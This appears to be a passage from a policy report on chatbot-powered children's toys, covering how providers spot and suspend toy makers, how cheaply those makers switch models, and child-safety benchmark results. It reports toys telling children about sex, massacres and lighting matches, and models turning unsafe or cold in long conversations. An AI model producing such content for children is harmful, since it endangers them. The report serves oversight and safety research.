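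The harder problem is that a classifier evaluates text, and much of the text that makes a toy unsuitable for children is ordinary for an adult. In November 2026 NBC News tested a plush cat, the Contixo AI Pixie-Paw, whose maker advertised "safe roleplay" for children as young as three. The cat described the mass killings and rapes of the Rohingya genocide and the Soviet massacre of Polish prisoners, as Tangermann (2026) reports in *AI-Powered “Safe Roleplay” Plushie for Kids Pulled From Shelves*. A history student might ask a chatbot for the same facts, so a classifier without information about the toy would be unlikely to flag them.

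Sexual content is easier to recognise, but it raises the same difficulty. OpenAI offers developers a free Moderation API that scores text for harmful content. One of its categories, "sexual/minors", covers sexual content *involving* people under 18. An explicit explanation that a toy bear gives *to* a child need not mention a minor, so it may register only as general sexual content, which some products for adults produce legitimately. OpenAI recommends the tool but does not require deployers to use it, and suggests they may prefer to build their own filter.

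A provider could instead look for signs of a child in the user's messages, such as short sentences or talk of kindergarten. These signs are unreliable because adults learning English also write short sentences, and a 12-year-old pupil and a 40-year-old parent can ask a tutoring app the same algebra questions. A voice would reveal more, and a toy that used OpenAI's Realtime API could send speech directly to the provider, but estimating age from recordings of children would create a privacy problem.

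Classifiers would work better if the provider first determined which accounts belong to makers of children's products and then applied stricter limits to those accounts. An answer about where to find knives could then trigger a warning if it came from a toy bear but not if it came from a cooking app.

### A worked example with invented numbers

Developer accounts belonging to makers of children's products are hard to find because they are rare. Suppose, for illustration, that a provider has 1,000,000 developer accounts and that 500 of them belong to such makers. Its classifier flags 90 per cent of those 500 accounts and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest.

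The classifier finds 450 of the 500 children's products. It also flags 1 per cent of the other 999,500 accounts, which is 9,995 false alarms. The share of flags that are right is

450 ÷ (450 + 9,995) = 4.3 per cent.

The classifier would flag about 23 accounts for every one that makes a children's product. Its error rate is small, but other accounts outnumber those that make children's products by almost 2,000 to one, so it would still flag many of them by mistake.

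Now suppose the provider asks every deployer at sign-up whether minors are likely to use the product. Of the 500 deployers with children's products, 400 say yes. Another 1,000 deployers without children's products also say yes, out of caution or by mistake. The provider then runs its classifier on everyone who said no.

| Method | Accounts flagged | Children's products among them | Share of flags that are right |
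|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier on all accounts, no question asked | 10,445 | 450 | 4.3% |
| Answer "yes" at sign-up | 1,400 | 400 | 29% |
| Classifier on accounts that answered "no" | 10,075 | 90 | 0.9% |

The sign-up question alone finds nearly as many children's products as the classifier did, with about an eighth as many accounts to review. Together they find 490 of the 500. But once the honest deployers have identified themselves, only 100 children's products remain among 998,600 accounts, and fewer than one in a hundred of the classifier's flags is correct. The true share would probably be lower, since a company that lies at sign-up may also keep the child's age out of its system prompt.

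When few flags are correct, a provider shouldn't suspend accounts automatically, because that would cut off thousands of innocent businesses, but employees can still review the flagged accounts. If an employee needs 15 minutes to check an account and the company's website, 10,445 flags would take about 2,600 hours, or a little over a year's work for one person. A large AI company could pay for that. Providers therefore have good reason to ask customers whether their products are for children, and those that haven't asked have little excuse for not reviewing the flagged accounts.

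A provider that knows an account belongs to a toy maker still has to notice when the toy breaks its rules. Suppose some children's products break a rule against harming minors. If the provider identifies 90 per cent of them as children's products but notices the harmful conversations in only a third of those, it catches 30 per cent of the products that break the rule. By the reasoning in the Kumma case, a suspension would then have to cost a deployer more than three times as much as compliance to deter breaches.

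### End-user identifiers

With each request, a deployer can send a code that represents the user, which OpenAI calls a safety identifier. OpenAI recommends creating the code by hashing the person's username or email address, which turns it into a string of characters that doesn't reveal the original. The same user has the same code each time, so OpenAI can connect several suspicious requests without learning who sent them.

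OpenAI recommends these identifiers for products that individuals use, but does not require them. According to its *API Safeguards Tools*, Anthropic also lets developers choose whether to pass on user IDs, which allow it to locate violations more precisely.

An identifier could help a provider tell a faulty toy from an unusual user, though it does not reveal whether the user is a child. Suppose a classifier flags 200 conversations from one deployer in a week. Without identifiers, the provider can't tell whether they came from one user or many. If they all carry the same identifier, somebody may be testing the toy or trying to provoke it. If they carry 180 different identifiers, the toy is malfunctioning in 180 homes.

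Sanctions on user identifiers suit a responsible company with a few users who break the rules. When OpenAI is highly confident that a user has violated its policy, it can block that user's identifier from its models, and it says that it cannot currently unblock one. With a chatbot toy, the company's product may be at fault and the user may be four years old. Blocking the identifier would stop the toy from talking to one child but leave the same product working in every other home. The sanction that would matter to a toy maker is the loss of access for the whole organisation, which OpenAI warns can follow repeated violations.

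A toy maker that expects trouble also has little reason to volunteer the identifiers, since they would make a widespread fault easier to see. An honest maker has more reason to provide them, because OpenAI says they reduce the chance that one user's misuse will disrupt service for everyone else.

### Audits

An audit can cover things that never pass through the provider's API. An auditor who visits a toy maker's website or buys the toy can see the age range on the box, the parental controls and the filter that checks replies on the maker's server. The auditor might also find that the toy offers a choice of models, as Kumma did, and that some children's conversations therefore go to another provider.

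No outside body makes Anthropic carry out the periodic audits it promises. Anthropic also has to know that an organisation serves minors before it can select that organisation for an audit. A company that registered as an individual developer and described its toy bear as a storytelling app might never be selected.

An auditor can look back only as far as the deployer's records go. Anthropic suggests that developers consider storing an ID with each API call, so they can find a particular conversation later, and setting up a team of people to review content that automatic tools mark as harmful. If a toy maker kept no records, an auditor can test how the toy behaves that day but cannot find out what it said to children the month before. The toy maker could also rewrite the system prompt after the auditor leaves.

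### Reports from outsiders

Someone who buys a toy and talks to it knows who it is for and what it says, which a provider struggles to learn, so it is unsurprising that the known cases began outside the providers. OpenAI suspended FoloToy after PIRG's report. In December 2025, after PIRG had found sexual content in Alilo's Smart AI Bunny, OpenAI said it was investigating Alilo and whether the company's traffic ran over OpenAI's API, according to *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*.

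OpenAI's statement about Alilo shows that the company had to investigate whether Alilo's toy bunny was using its models, even though it already had the toy maker's name and a description of the toy's behaviour. The result of the investigation is unclear, and the bunny failed PIRG's test again a year later.

Testers could make such an investigation easier by saying an unusual sentence to a toy and writing down the time. A provider that stores its traffic could then search for the sentence and find the account that sent it. The search would work whatever model the seller claims to use, as long as the speech-recognition software transcribes the sentence correctly. A provider that finds nothing in complete records could be fairly confident that the toy was running on someone else's model.

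Reports from outsiders are voluntary and cover few toys. They also tend to arrive when a toy is already on sale, and a retailer may be the one to respond. After NBC contacted the retailers that sold the Contixo cat, Walmart, Target and Macy's agreed to remove it from their online stores. Giella (2026) reports in *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns* that Amazon removed toys from Contixo and at least seven other brands after a PIRG report and a letter from campaigners. Toys that children already own continue to send requests to a provider after retailers stop selling them.

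FoloToy is the only toy maker in these cases whose suspension a provider has confirmed, which is too little evidence to show how well providers' own monitoring works. Providers may rarely suspend other makers of children's products, or they may do so privately. OpenAI told PIRG that it takes enforcement action but did not say against how many developers. A total for all banned accounts would help little, because it would mix toy makers with spammers and fraudsters. More useful figures would be how many children's products a provider knows about, including tutoring and companion apps, how many of those it has suspended, and in how many cases it found the problem before anyone outside complained. A provider that had found 45 of 50 cases itself would have a strong answer to PIRG.

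### Traffic that providers see only in part

All of this assumes that the toy maker has its own account with the provider and that the provider can read and keep the requests. Some common commercial arrangements don't meet one or both of these conditions.

If a toy maker uses a gateway, its requests may reach the provider under the gateway's account. The provider can still read the system prompt and the conversation, including any mention of a bear and a five-year-old. But the account name and any sign-up answers are the gateway's.

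A toy's flagged requests can also go unnoticed among a gateway's harmless traffic. If a classifier flags 2 per cent of a toy's requests, the toy maker's own account would show 2,000 flags per 100,000 requests, which should attract attention. But if the toy accounts for one in every thousand requests through a gateway, it adds only 2 flags per 100,000. A provider that judged accounts by their overall flag rate would miss it. Separate identifiers for the gateway's customers would solve this problem, if the gateway chose to send them.

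A toy maker can have its account with a cloud company instead of the model's developer, and the cloud company may run the model on its own machines. Unless the cloud company shares requests with the developer, the developer has no system prompt to read and no traffic to classify. Anthropic advises customers of Bedrock, Amazon's cloud service for AI models, to switch on private storage for prompts and replies "for your own evaluation", but those records are then held by the deployer, whose conduct is in question. When Google sells Gemini through its own cloud, it is both the developer and the cloud company, so only its contracts and the design of its systems limit what it can see.

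Under a no-retention contract, the provider agrees not to store requests and replies after processing them. Businesses want these contracts for confidentiality, and a toy maker has a good reason to ask for one because the text consists of children's conversations. The provider can still run a classifier while it handles a request, and it may see a long conversation whole because the toy maker's server resends the earlier part each time. But it can't review conversations afterward. If PIRG reported that a toy bear had given a child dangerous advice on Tuesday, the provider would have no record of that day's conversations to search, and it couldn't count how many other children had heard the same thing unless the contract let it keep a tally of flags.

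## How easily a deployer can change provider

When OpenAI suspended FoloToy in November 2025, the toy company was already connected to another provider, and owners of its Kumma toy could select a Mistral model on its web portal. A toy maker with a single provider would have to build a new connection before its toys could talk again. How easily a deployer can switch affects two of the conditions for a usage policy to govern its product: losing access must be worse for the deployer than complying, and no replacement with weaker rules can be available.

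Estimates of how hard it is to change provider vary partly because they describe different jobs. The quickest is connecting a new model so that the toy answers at all. Getting answers as good as before takes longer, since the deployer may have to rewrite its system prompt and compare several models. Keeping the toy as safe as before requires separate tests. A toy maker suspended by its provider only has to connect a new model to resume sales. It also has a reason to work on quality, because bad answers bring complaints, but parents may not discover for months that a toy has become less safe.

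### Connecting a new model

A deployer's server sends each request to a web address, along with a key that identifies the account and the name of the model to use. Some of OpenAI's competitors accept requests in OpenAI's format. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* explains how to reach Claude using OpenAI's software development kit (SDK), the code library that developers use to call OpenAI's models. The developer changes the address, the key and the model name, and some keys need an extra line in each request.

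Anthropic intends this arrangement mainly for testing and comparing models and does not consider it ready for long-term use in most products, so a careful toy maker would rewrite its connection for Anthropic's own API. DeepInfra, which hosts more than 100 open-weight models, lists the same three changes and says OpenAI's official code libraries work with its service without modification.

With a gateway, the developer changes only the model name. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenRouter, the leading gateway, offers hundreds of models and charges 5.5 per cent on the credits customers buy. Developers can also choose fallback models in advance and set the conditions for switching to them. If a suspension made requests fail, a fallback could keep a toy talking before the toy company knew about the suspension.

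Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, measured how much code people change when they have to replace a model. Providers regularly retire old models, and every request to a retired model fails, much as it would after a suspension. Kim searched the code-sharing site GitHub for changes that replaced models retired by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google between 2024 and 2026. In 78 per cent of these cases, the application relied on prompts alone, with no custom-trained model, document search or other tools. The median change to such an application added six lines of code. A simple chatbot toy is probably this kind of application. However, most of the changes in Kim's data stayed with the same provider, and switching providers would also require a new address and key.

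Changing provider can take more work when a toy uses speech. If the toy maker uses separate services for speech recognition and for the voice, it can replace the text model and keep the others. If the toy sends sound directly to one provider, as OpenAI's Realtime API allows, a suspension removes the speech recognition and the voice along with the model. The toy maker then has to replace all three, and children will notice that the toy sounds different.

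### Matching the old model's quality

Models respond differently to the same instructions. In *PromptBridge*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tuned prompts for particular models on a programming test, then used them with other models. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, solved 68.70 per cent of the tasks with the best prompt for GPT-5 and 79.47 per cent with its own best prompt. The loss was small in the other direction. GPT-5 solved 96.95 per cent with Llama's prompt and 99.39 per cent with its own.

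These gaps measure the performance a deployer loses by not rewriting its prompt for the new model. A better model with an imperfect prompt may still beat the old model with its original prompt, so the gaps do not show that switching makes the product worse. They also matter less if software can do the rewriting. Wang and colleagues built a method that translates prompts from one model to another, and on one software-engineering test it improved results by 27.39 per cent over reusing the old prompt with OpenAI's o3.

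Two studies from 2026 compared prompts borrowed from another model with the new model's ordinary prompt, rather than its best one, and got different results. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* reports that, on chess puzzles, prompts tuned for one model helped another in 31 of 49 pairings and hurt in 16. *Surrogate Fidelity*, which used a test of logical inference and 11 models, reports that borrowed prompts lowered accuracy by 1.4 per cent on average. Neither result suggests that an old prompt usually stops working on a new model. But a toy's tone with a five-year-old is harder to score than chess or logic problems, which have right answers.

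Commercial products show similar effects. *Prompt Migration* (Tripathi, Nema and colleagues, 2025) reports that prompts from Tursio, a company that sells search software to businesses, passed all of its tests on GPT-4-32k, but only 98 per cent on GPT-4.1 and 97.3 per cent on GPT-4.5-preview. Some failures occurred because the replies were in a format that Tursio's software could not read. The company rewrote its prompts with more explicit instructions, and they again passed every test on GPT-4.1. It also wrote 110 new test questions for future changes of model, which took manual work and a good knowledge of its customers' data.

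The most detailed account of a move between providers comes from Verint, whose software answers questions for customer-service staff. The software handles about 5.3 million chats a month in six regions and ran on Claude 3 Haiku, which Anthropic was about to retire. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) describes how Verint chose a replacement from 11 models that had already passed its checks on privacy, bias, licensing and cost.

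Verint rejected two of OpenAI's open-weight models because they did not reliably produce the format its software needed. It rejected three other models because it could not be confident that they answered better than the old one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered well but took 1.73 to 1.89 seconds, compared with 1.06 to 1.19 for the old model. In a toy, speech recognition and voice generation would add to that delay, and a child might start talking again before the toy had answered.

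Most of the five remaining models were unavailable in some regions that Verint served, and the company also needed good results in many languages. It chose Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, for most of the work and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite for questions that involved files. Casey and colleagues expected equal or better quality, faster replies and lower costs. The old prompt worked surprisingly well on the new models. The team also rewrote it for Nova 2 Lite, both by hand and with automatic tools, but no version was clearly better.

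Verint's process was thorough because large companies depend on its answers. A small toy maker could skip most of those steps, try a few models for an afternoon, and choose the one that sounded best.

### Checking that the toy is still safe

A quality test can miss a loss of safety, or even score it as an improvement. If a child asks a toy bear where to find matches and the bear answers correctly, a test of correctness counts that as a success. Casey and colleagues measured wrong answers, refusals and style, and used the rate of wrong answers as a stand-in for harm. That is reasonable for a tool used by customer-service staff, but a toy maker would need to test for harm through long conversations about sex, drugs and dangerous objects, as PIRG did.

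In Kim's sample, only 4.5 per cent of the messages describing a change of model mentioned an evaluation or regression tests, which check that a program still does what it did before. Some developers will have tested without saying so, but most appear to have just changed the model's name and seen that the application worked.

A toy maker that changes provider can keep its system prompt and its own filters, but it loses the old model's safety training, and models differ in how well they refuse harmful requests. The toy maker can't know how much it was relying on that training until it tests the new model with its existing prompt and filters. It also has little commercial reason to delay sales while it runs those tests.

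### What deployers do when they can move

Gateway data show that demand can shift quickly between providers. Demirer and colleagues report that Anthropic, Google and xAI each held the largest share of OpenRouter's traffic at some point in 2025. None of the ten most popular models that December had existed in February. By July 2026, closed models from the four leading US laboratories handled only 23 per cent of the gateway's traffic, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026), although their total use was still growing.

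This does not mean that the typical company changes provider every few months. Developers join a gateway partly because they want to switch, and the shares can also change when new customers arrive without any old customer leaving. MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don’t Tell Us* expresses surprise that older models on OpenRouter often keep their users after newer ones appear, even though swapping is so easy there. Trying out models may be expensive, or developers may have built their applications around a particular one. *State of AI* (2026), based on 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic, finds that many customers pay more for quality or stability, so models are not yet interchangeable goods. (A token is a piece of text, often part of a word.)

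Demirer and colleagues found that on Microsoft's Azure cloud service, which has more ordinary business customers, more than half of firms used a single model in any given month of the study period. Most firms that used several still sent over 90 per cent of their traffic to one, and the researchers interpret the rest as experimentation. Even a small experiment is useful to a suspended company, though, because it has already opened and connected an account elsewhere.

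Surveys of buyers are weaker evidence. A web article, State of AI's *AI Vendor Lock-In*, cites a survey from November 2025 in which 94 per cent of 540 IT leaders feared becoming locked in to a supplier. The software company Parallels ran the survey, and this fear is little evidence of how hard it would be to leave.

Most customers stay with the same provider when it retires a model they use. Of the 2,236 changes Kim found that named the new model, only 8 per cent went to another provider, and a further 16 per cent added a second provider alongside the first. Customers whose model is retired can usually move to a newer one on the same account, but suspended customers can't. Kim's figure is therefore better evidence of what developers prefer than of what they could do if they had to.

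The same data suggest that deployers may be slow to change. An estimated 82 per cent of the moves away from retired models came after the shutdown date, even though the providers had given notice, often of two months or more. Of the late changes, only 9 per cent came within a week of the shutdown and 27 per cent within a month. Some of these applications were no longer in use, and in others the old model may have kept working for a time. A toy company would act faster, since its customers would complain as soon as their toys stopped talking. But someone must still notice the problem and have time to fix it, even if the change takes only six lines, and a suspended deployer may get no warning.

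### Deployers that would find it hard to leave

Companies that have fine-tuned a provider's model, which means training it further on their own examples, have the most technical work to do when they change provider. A company might fine-tune a model to speak like a cartoon character, for example. If the provider owns the underlying model and keeps it on its servers, the company cannot take the fine-tuned version elsewhere. It can keep its examples, but it has to train another model on them and test the result. In Kim's data, the median change to an application with a fine-tuned model added 693 lines of code, over a hundred times the median for applications that relied on prompts, though only 62 of the changes were to applications with fine-tuned models.

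Contracts can make it even harder to change provider. Narayanan and Kapur argue in *Up the Stack* that switching costs are minimal for companies that only buy a model's output, because routing tools have removed most of the technical difficulty. They expect AI companies to keep customers through measures such as multi-year agreements, prepaid credits and minimum spending commitments. A toy company in a partnership like the one Mattel announced with OpenAI in June 2025 could lose joint products and publicity, as well as access to a model, if it changed provider. It might also have designed its products around features that only one provider offers.

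A toy's maker may also be reluctant to change models because doing so can change the toy's character. Narayanan and Kapur cite the protests by users attached to GPT-4o, which led OpenAI to bring the model back. A child may be just as attached to the way a bear talks, which a new model can suddenly change. The provider's name also has some value in advertising. FoloToy has advertised Kumma as "Powered By GPT", a claim it would have to drop if it moved to another company's model.

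Regional limits narrow the choice of models for companies that sell in many countries. Verint could not use one model everywhere for every task, partly because some customers needed their data to stay in a particular region. A toy company that sold across Europe and Asia might face the same problem, but a small company selling in one country would not.

All these obstacles to switching mainly affect large companies with custom models, long contracts and international sales. Such companies usually have a reputation to protect and lawyers who read usage policies, so they probably need the least deterrence from breaking them. A small company that sells a plush animal running on a rented model and a system prompt can change provider almost immediately.

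### Open-weight models as the limiting case

A toy maker that moves to an open-weight model can choose between many companies that will run it. Demirer and colleagues found that the number of companies offering to run models for others, most of them serving open-weight ones, grew from 27 in early 2025 to 90 by the end of that year, and that more than 20 of them offered some of the most popular models. If one host suspended the toy maker under its own usage policy, the toy maker could take the same model to another host. It would not have to rewrite its prompt, though it should still test the toy. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) shows that hosts of the same model differ in price, speed, compatibility and error handling, and its data do not establish that their answers are equally good.

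Price is no obstacle to switching to an open-weight model. Demirer and colleagues calculate that open-weight models cost about 90 per cent less than closed models with similar scores on tests of ability. A toy also has little need for the most capable models. On OpenRouter, people who use models for role-play, which is similar to what a talking toy does, mostly choose models much less capable than the best available. Verint's experience suggests that an open-weight model can replace a closed one even in a demanding business product.

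The toy maker can also run the model on a server that it controls. This takes more skill than calling an API, because the toy maker has to rent or buy suitable hardware and keep the service running. But providers then can't monitor or suspend its use, and a model such as Mixtral-8x7B has no use restrictions.

The condition that no replacement with weaker rules be available cannot be met as long as a toy maker can download a model good enough for a toy. Even if OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agreed on identical rules for children's products and enforced them perfectly, a toy maker could still switch to a downloaded model. The agreement would affect only deployers that wanted something the closed models did better.

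A suspended company might also return to the same provider under another name. If that worked, it could keep the same model and would have to do almost none of the work of switching.

### When the threat of suspension deters

The earlier condition for deterrence treated the cost of a suspension as a single amount. It helps to divide it into *S*, the switching cost in the narrow sense of money spent on the move, and *L*, the sales lost because of the suspension. With *c* still the cost of compliance and *p* the chance of detection, a deployer that considers only money complies if

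*c* < *p*(*S* + *L*).

Suppose proper filters and tests would cost a small toy maker $50,000, and the provider detects one breach in five. If caught, the toy maker would spend $10,000 moving to another provider and lose $30,000 in sales. These numbers, like the others in the table, are illustrative. The expected cost of breaking the rules is 0.2 × ($10,000 + $30,000) = $8,000, so the toy maker saves $42,000 on average by ignoring the policy. If it stood to lose $1,000,000 in sales, the expected cost would be $202,000 and it would comply.

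| Toy maker | *p* | *S* | *L* | *p*(*S* + *L*) | Complies at *c* = $50,000? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small seller | 0.2 | $10,000 | $30,000 | $8,000 | No |
| Small seller, every breach detected | 1 | $10,000 | $30,000 | $40,000 | No |
| Small seller, harder move | 0.2 | $100,000 | $30,000 | $26,000 | No |
| Large brand | 0.2 | $10,000 | $1,000,000 | $202,000 | Yes |

Better detection alone would not make the small seller comply. Even if the provider caught every breach, a suspension would cost the seller $40,000, which is less than the cost of compliance. A tenfold increase in the switching cost would not make it comply either. With *p* at 0.2, the seller would comply only if it stood to lose more than $240,000 in sales.

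Kumma costs $99, so selling about 300 bears brings in $30,000, about 2,400 brings in $240,000 and about 10,000 brings in $1,000,000. A company would have to miss more sales than that to lose those amounts, because it either saves the cost of making an unsold bear or can sell it later. It could also lose subscription income if the toys stop working. FoloToy charges $4.90 a month after a free first month, so a company with 10,000 owners paying that price could lose $49,000 a month.

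Lost sales also depend on how quickly the toy maker can connect a new model. If the small seller takes in $3,000 a day, it loses $30,000 when connecting a new model takes ten days. If it can reconnect its toys in one day, it loses only $3,000, and the expected cost of breaking the rules falls from $8,000 to $2,600. Easier connection therefore reduces *L* as well as *S*. Lost sales can also make the toys less safe by giving the company a reason to test a new model less, because each day of testing costs it another $3,000.

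Whether a toy maker complies also depends on the next provider's rules. If every alternative provider required compliance before the toy could go back on sale, a company that was caught would pay for the move, the lost sales and compliance, which for the small seller comes to $90,000. That seller would comply from the start if the chance of detection were above 56 per cent. If it could move to a provider with weaker rules, even certain detection would not make it comply.

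The formula leaves out motives other than money. Many toy makers would not want their products to talk to children about sex even if no provider objected, and others would worry about lawsuits. It also assumes that the toy maker knows the numbers. A company that overestimates the chance of detection may comply when breaking the policy would have been cheaper, and one that has never read the policy can't make the calculation.

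### Publicity and delay

So far, it seems that a provider's power over a toy ends when the toy maker leaves, and that a small toy maker can leave cheaply. Someone who thinks suspensions work can answer that the main penalty is the suspension itself, which makes news, worries parents and shops, and stops sales at a bad moment, rather than the switching cost. Toys sell mostly before Christmas, so a two-week delay in November can cost more than a two-month delay in spring. On this view, a deployer fears a large *L* even when *S* is tiny.

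The case of Kumma, FoloToy's bear, gives some support for this. FoloToy paused sales of its whole range, although it had another provider's model available and could probably have used it to keep the bear talking. The bear also did better in PIRG's later tests. If FoloToy had really left OpenAI by then, changing provider need not make a toy worse.

The improvement is harder to attribute to the suspension. The suspension gave reporters a second story and made the first look more serious, but PIRG's report had come out a day earlier, and FoloToy might have paused its sales because of that alone. Alilo's bunny failed again after bad publicity and no confirmed suspension, which could suggest that suspensions help, but comparing two companies isn't enough to show that they do.

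The publicity also depended on an outside group, PIRG, buying the toy and on OpenAI confirming the suspension when asked. A provider that spots a breach in its own traffic may suspend the toy maker without telling anyone else. Parents and shops then don't know about the suspension, so the toy maker loses only the sales it misses while connecting another model. If OpenAI had quietly suspended FoloToy in the spring, before PIRG tested the bear, FoloToy could have made Mistral the default that afternoon and lost almost no sales.

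## What a model change does to a product's safety

If a toy maker replaced the model in its talking bear, the bear would keep the same fur, name and system prompt, and parents would think they had the same product. How much its safety changed would depend on how much of the bear's good behaviour had come from the old model and how much from the toy maker's own rules and filters.

FoloToy attributes the safety of its toys to the rules and filters. On this view, a new model may change how Kumma talks, but the same rules still determine what a child can hear.

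The opposing view is that those rules may not cover a new model's problems, because a toy maker writes them by testing a system prompt and a filter on one model and fixing what goes wrong. If that model already declines to discuss knives, the toy maker never sees a bad answer about them and may never write a rule against one. The gap appears only when a new model gives such an answer.

### The same instructions on different models

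*MinorBench* (Khoo, Chua and Shong, 2025) compares six models by giving them the same 299 questions under the same four system prompts. The researchers wrote questions that a chatbot for children should decline, basing some on the logs of a school chatbot that pupils had asked about sex, bombs and how to pickpocket a teacher. The first prompt said only that the chatbot was a teaching assistant for children. The second made it a maths tutor for 12-year-olds, the third also told it not to answer anything irrelevant, and the fourth added a reminder to keep its answers safe and appropriate for the child's age.

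| Model | Assistant for children | Maths tutor | Tutor, nothing irrelevant | Same, plus safety reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 4.3% | 56.2% | 97.0% | 89.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 5.7% | 70.6% | 96.3% | 85.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8.4% | 31.4% | 92.6% | 71.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 29.4% | 65.9% | 87.3% | 66.6% |
| o3-mini | 5.4% | 28.8% | 76.6% | 44.1% |
| R1 distilled (Llama 3.3 70B) | 6.4% | 17.1% | 22.4% | 19.1% |

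The percentages are the shares of questions that each model refused. Under the third prompt, Llama 3.3 70B refused 92.6 per cent. The R1 model, a version of Llama 3.3 70B that DeepSeek trained further to reason step by step, refused only 22.4 per cent. A toy maker that switched from Llama 3.3 70B to the R1 model and kept the same prompt would have lost most of its protection.

Surprisingly, the safety reminder lowered the refusal rate of all six models, with o3-mini's falling from 76.6 to 44.1 per cent. The reminder may have led the models to attempt a gentle answer instead of declining. Khoo and colleagues counted any substantial answer as a failure, so some of these failures may have been harmless. Their strictest prompts would also be little use in a teddy bear, which has to talk about whatever interests the child and can't refuse everything outside one subject as a maths tutor can.

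These results can be used to estimate how good a filter has to be for FoloToy's view to hold. Suppose a toy maker adds a filter that blocks 95 per cent of unsuitable answers, whichever model writes them. With the third prompt, GPT-4o-mini answers 3 per cent of the questions, so 0.15 per cent get an answer that passes the filter. R1 answers 77.6 per cent, so 3.9 per cent get an answer that passes, about 26 times as many. To make a toy that uses R1 as safe as one that uses GPT-4o-mini, the filter would have to block 99.8 per cent of R1's unsuitable answers.

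A toy maker can therefore ignore the choice of model only if its filter is almost perfect or its product gives the model very little freedom. A toy that used a model only to choose between stories an editor had approved would be about equally safe with any of the six. Kumma holds open conversations, so its safety depends much more on its model.

### Newer models

The models in that test are now old, but newer ones still differ widely. KORA, a public benchmark, uses simulated conversations with children to test models for 25 kinds of risk. Herlin's *We Tested 32 AI Models for Child Safety* reports median scores of 75 per cent for Anthropic's models, 55 per cent for OpenAI's and 13 per cent for Mistral's. OpenAI's best and worst models were 53 points apart, so a product maker can tell little about a particular model's safety from its provider alone.

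Some safety instructions do work on many models. KORA tested 32 models with and without a prompt that gave the child's age, and all of them did better with it, by 26 points on average. *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (Arif, Borah and Mihalcea, 2026) found a similar result with 13 models and questions suited to ages 7 to 11. On a scale from 1 to 5, the models scored between 2.74 and 3.31 when nothing suggested that a child was asking. When the system prompt indicated that a child was asking, every model scored above 3.8 and the best reached 4.98. This partly supports FoloToy, since a toy maker that states the child's age can expect some benefit from any model, though the size of the benefit depends on the model.

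Benchmarks also disagree about which models are safe. *CAREBench* (Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models with 500 prompts and found failure rates from 2.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5 to 58.0 per cent for GPT-5.4. Yet Herlin places GPT-5.4 near the top for online safety and for physical and legal safety. The results differ partly because CAREBench includes many prompts from people trying to harm children, such as requests for help impersonating someone a child trusts, which toys rarely receive.

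For a toy maker, the results on prompts from children matter more than the overall rate, and can be quite different. Claude Fable 5 failed on 2.3 per cent of prompts overall, but on 17 per cent of those about emotional dependency. GPT-5.5 failed on 44 per cent of the emotional dependency prompts. A toy maker that chose a model by its overall score could easily miss this weakness, which is serious in a product that introduces itself as a child's best friend.

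A more capable model is not necessarily safer for a young child. In one test item from Cohere Labs Community's *Talking to a 4-Year-Old*, a child mentions a skirt. Three larger models asked for details of the clothing, which the testers counted as a privacy failure, while the smallest model said that skirts were cool. One item proves little, but it shows how asking follow-up questions, which makes a chatbot engaging, can be wrong for a four-year-old.

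### When a new model is safer

A model change can also make a product safer. According to Herlin, OpenAI's score on KORA rose by nearly 40 points between GPT-4o, Kumma's original default, and GPT-5.2. Krishna-Kumar and colleagues found GPT-5.5 much safer than GPT-5.4. A rule that discouraged every model change would have kept toys on GPT-4o, which would have been worse for children.

But newer versions are sometimes worse. GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.4 both scored lower on KORA than GPT-5.2, and the scores of xAI's Grok fell by about 11 points over three consecutive releases. A toy maker that stays with its provider and accepts each upgrade therefore needs to retest too.

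Herlin's *How Product Builders are Using KORA to Make Their Apps Safer* reports that Pebble, a company that used KORA to test its own product, changed provider because of the results. Pebble then revised its system prompt to suit the new model and ran the benchmark again. Herlin gives no scores from before and after the change, so the size of any improvement is unknown. Still, testing before changing the model and again after adjusting the prompt is a sensible order for a deployer to follow.

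### Longer conversations and filters that miss

Most of these comparisons use single questions or short exchanges, but some models become much less safe as a conversation continues. *CompanionSafe* (Liao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models playing the same companions, such as a friend or confidant, while another model played a user trying to provoke a particular kind of harm. On average, 9.80 per cent of conversations became unsafe when the companion replied once, and 28.14 per cent when it replied seven times. The simulated users were not specifically children and were deliberately trying to provoke harm, so these are not rates for ordinary play.

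The differences between models also grew. GPT-5.6 Luna's unsafe rate rose from 1.24 to 5.39 per cent, and Qwen3-32B's from 23.02 to 57.91 per cent. Qwen3-32B, which Verint chose for customer service, may suit that job and still be a poor choice for a toy. Only 16.42 per cent of the unsafe seven-reply conversations became unsafe in the first reply, so a toy maker that asked one question per subject would miss most of these failures.

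Arif and colleagues also ran longer conversations, in which a simulated child asked five questions. The replies tended to get worse as the conversation went on, and telling the model the child's age raised the scores but did not slow the decline. The decline came mainly from blunt refusals and less emotional support, and harmful content did not generally increase. In a long conversation, one model might therefore become explicit, as Kumma did on GPT-4o, while another might become cold to an upset child, which a filter for sexual content would miss.

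Liao and colleagues also tested filters on this kind of conversation. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which a toy maker can keep when it changes provider, scored about 37 out of 100 on a measure that combines how many harms a filter finds with how many of its alarms are correct. A filter that the researchers had trained on failures from their own benchmark scored 68, though this training gave it an advantage because the test conversations were similar. Still, the low score for OpenAI's filter suggests that keeping the same filter gives little protection against a manipulative or controlling new model if the filter was already poor at spotting such behaviour.

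### Tests of finished toys

A model's benchmark score leaves out many other parts of a toy. KORA's standard test, for example, does not cover filters that check the model's replies. PIRG tested complete toys, including Kumma, which said where to find matches when it ran on GPT-4o and explained how to light one when it ran on Mistral Large.

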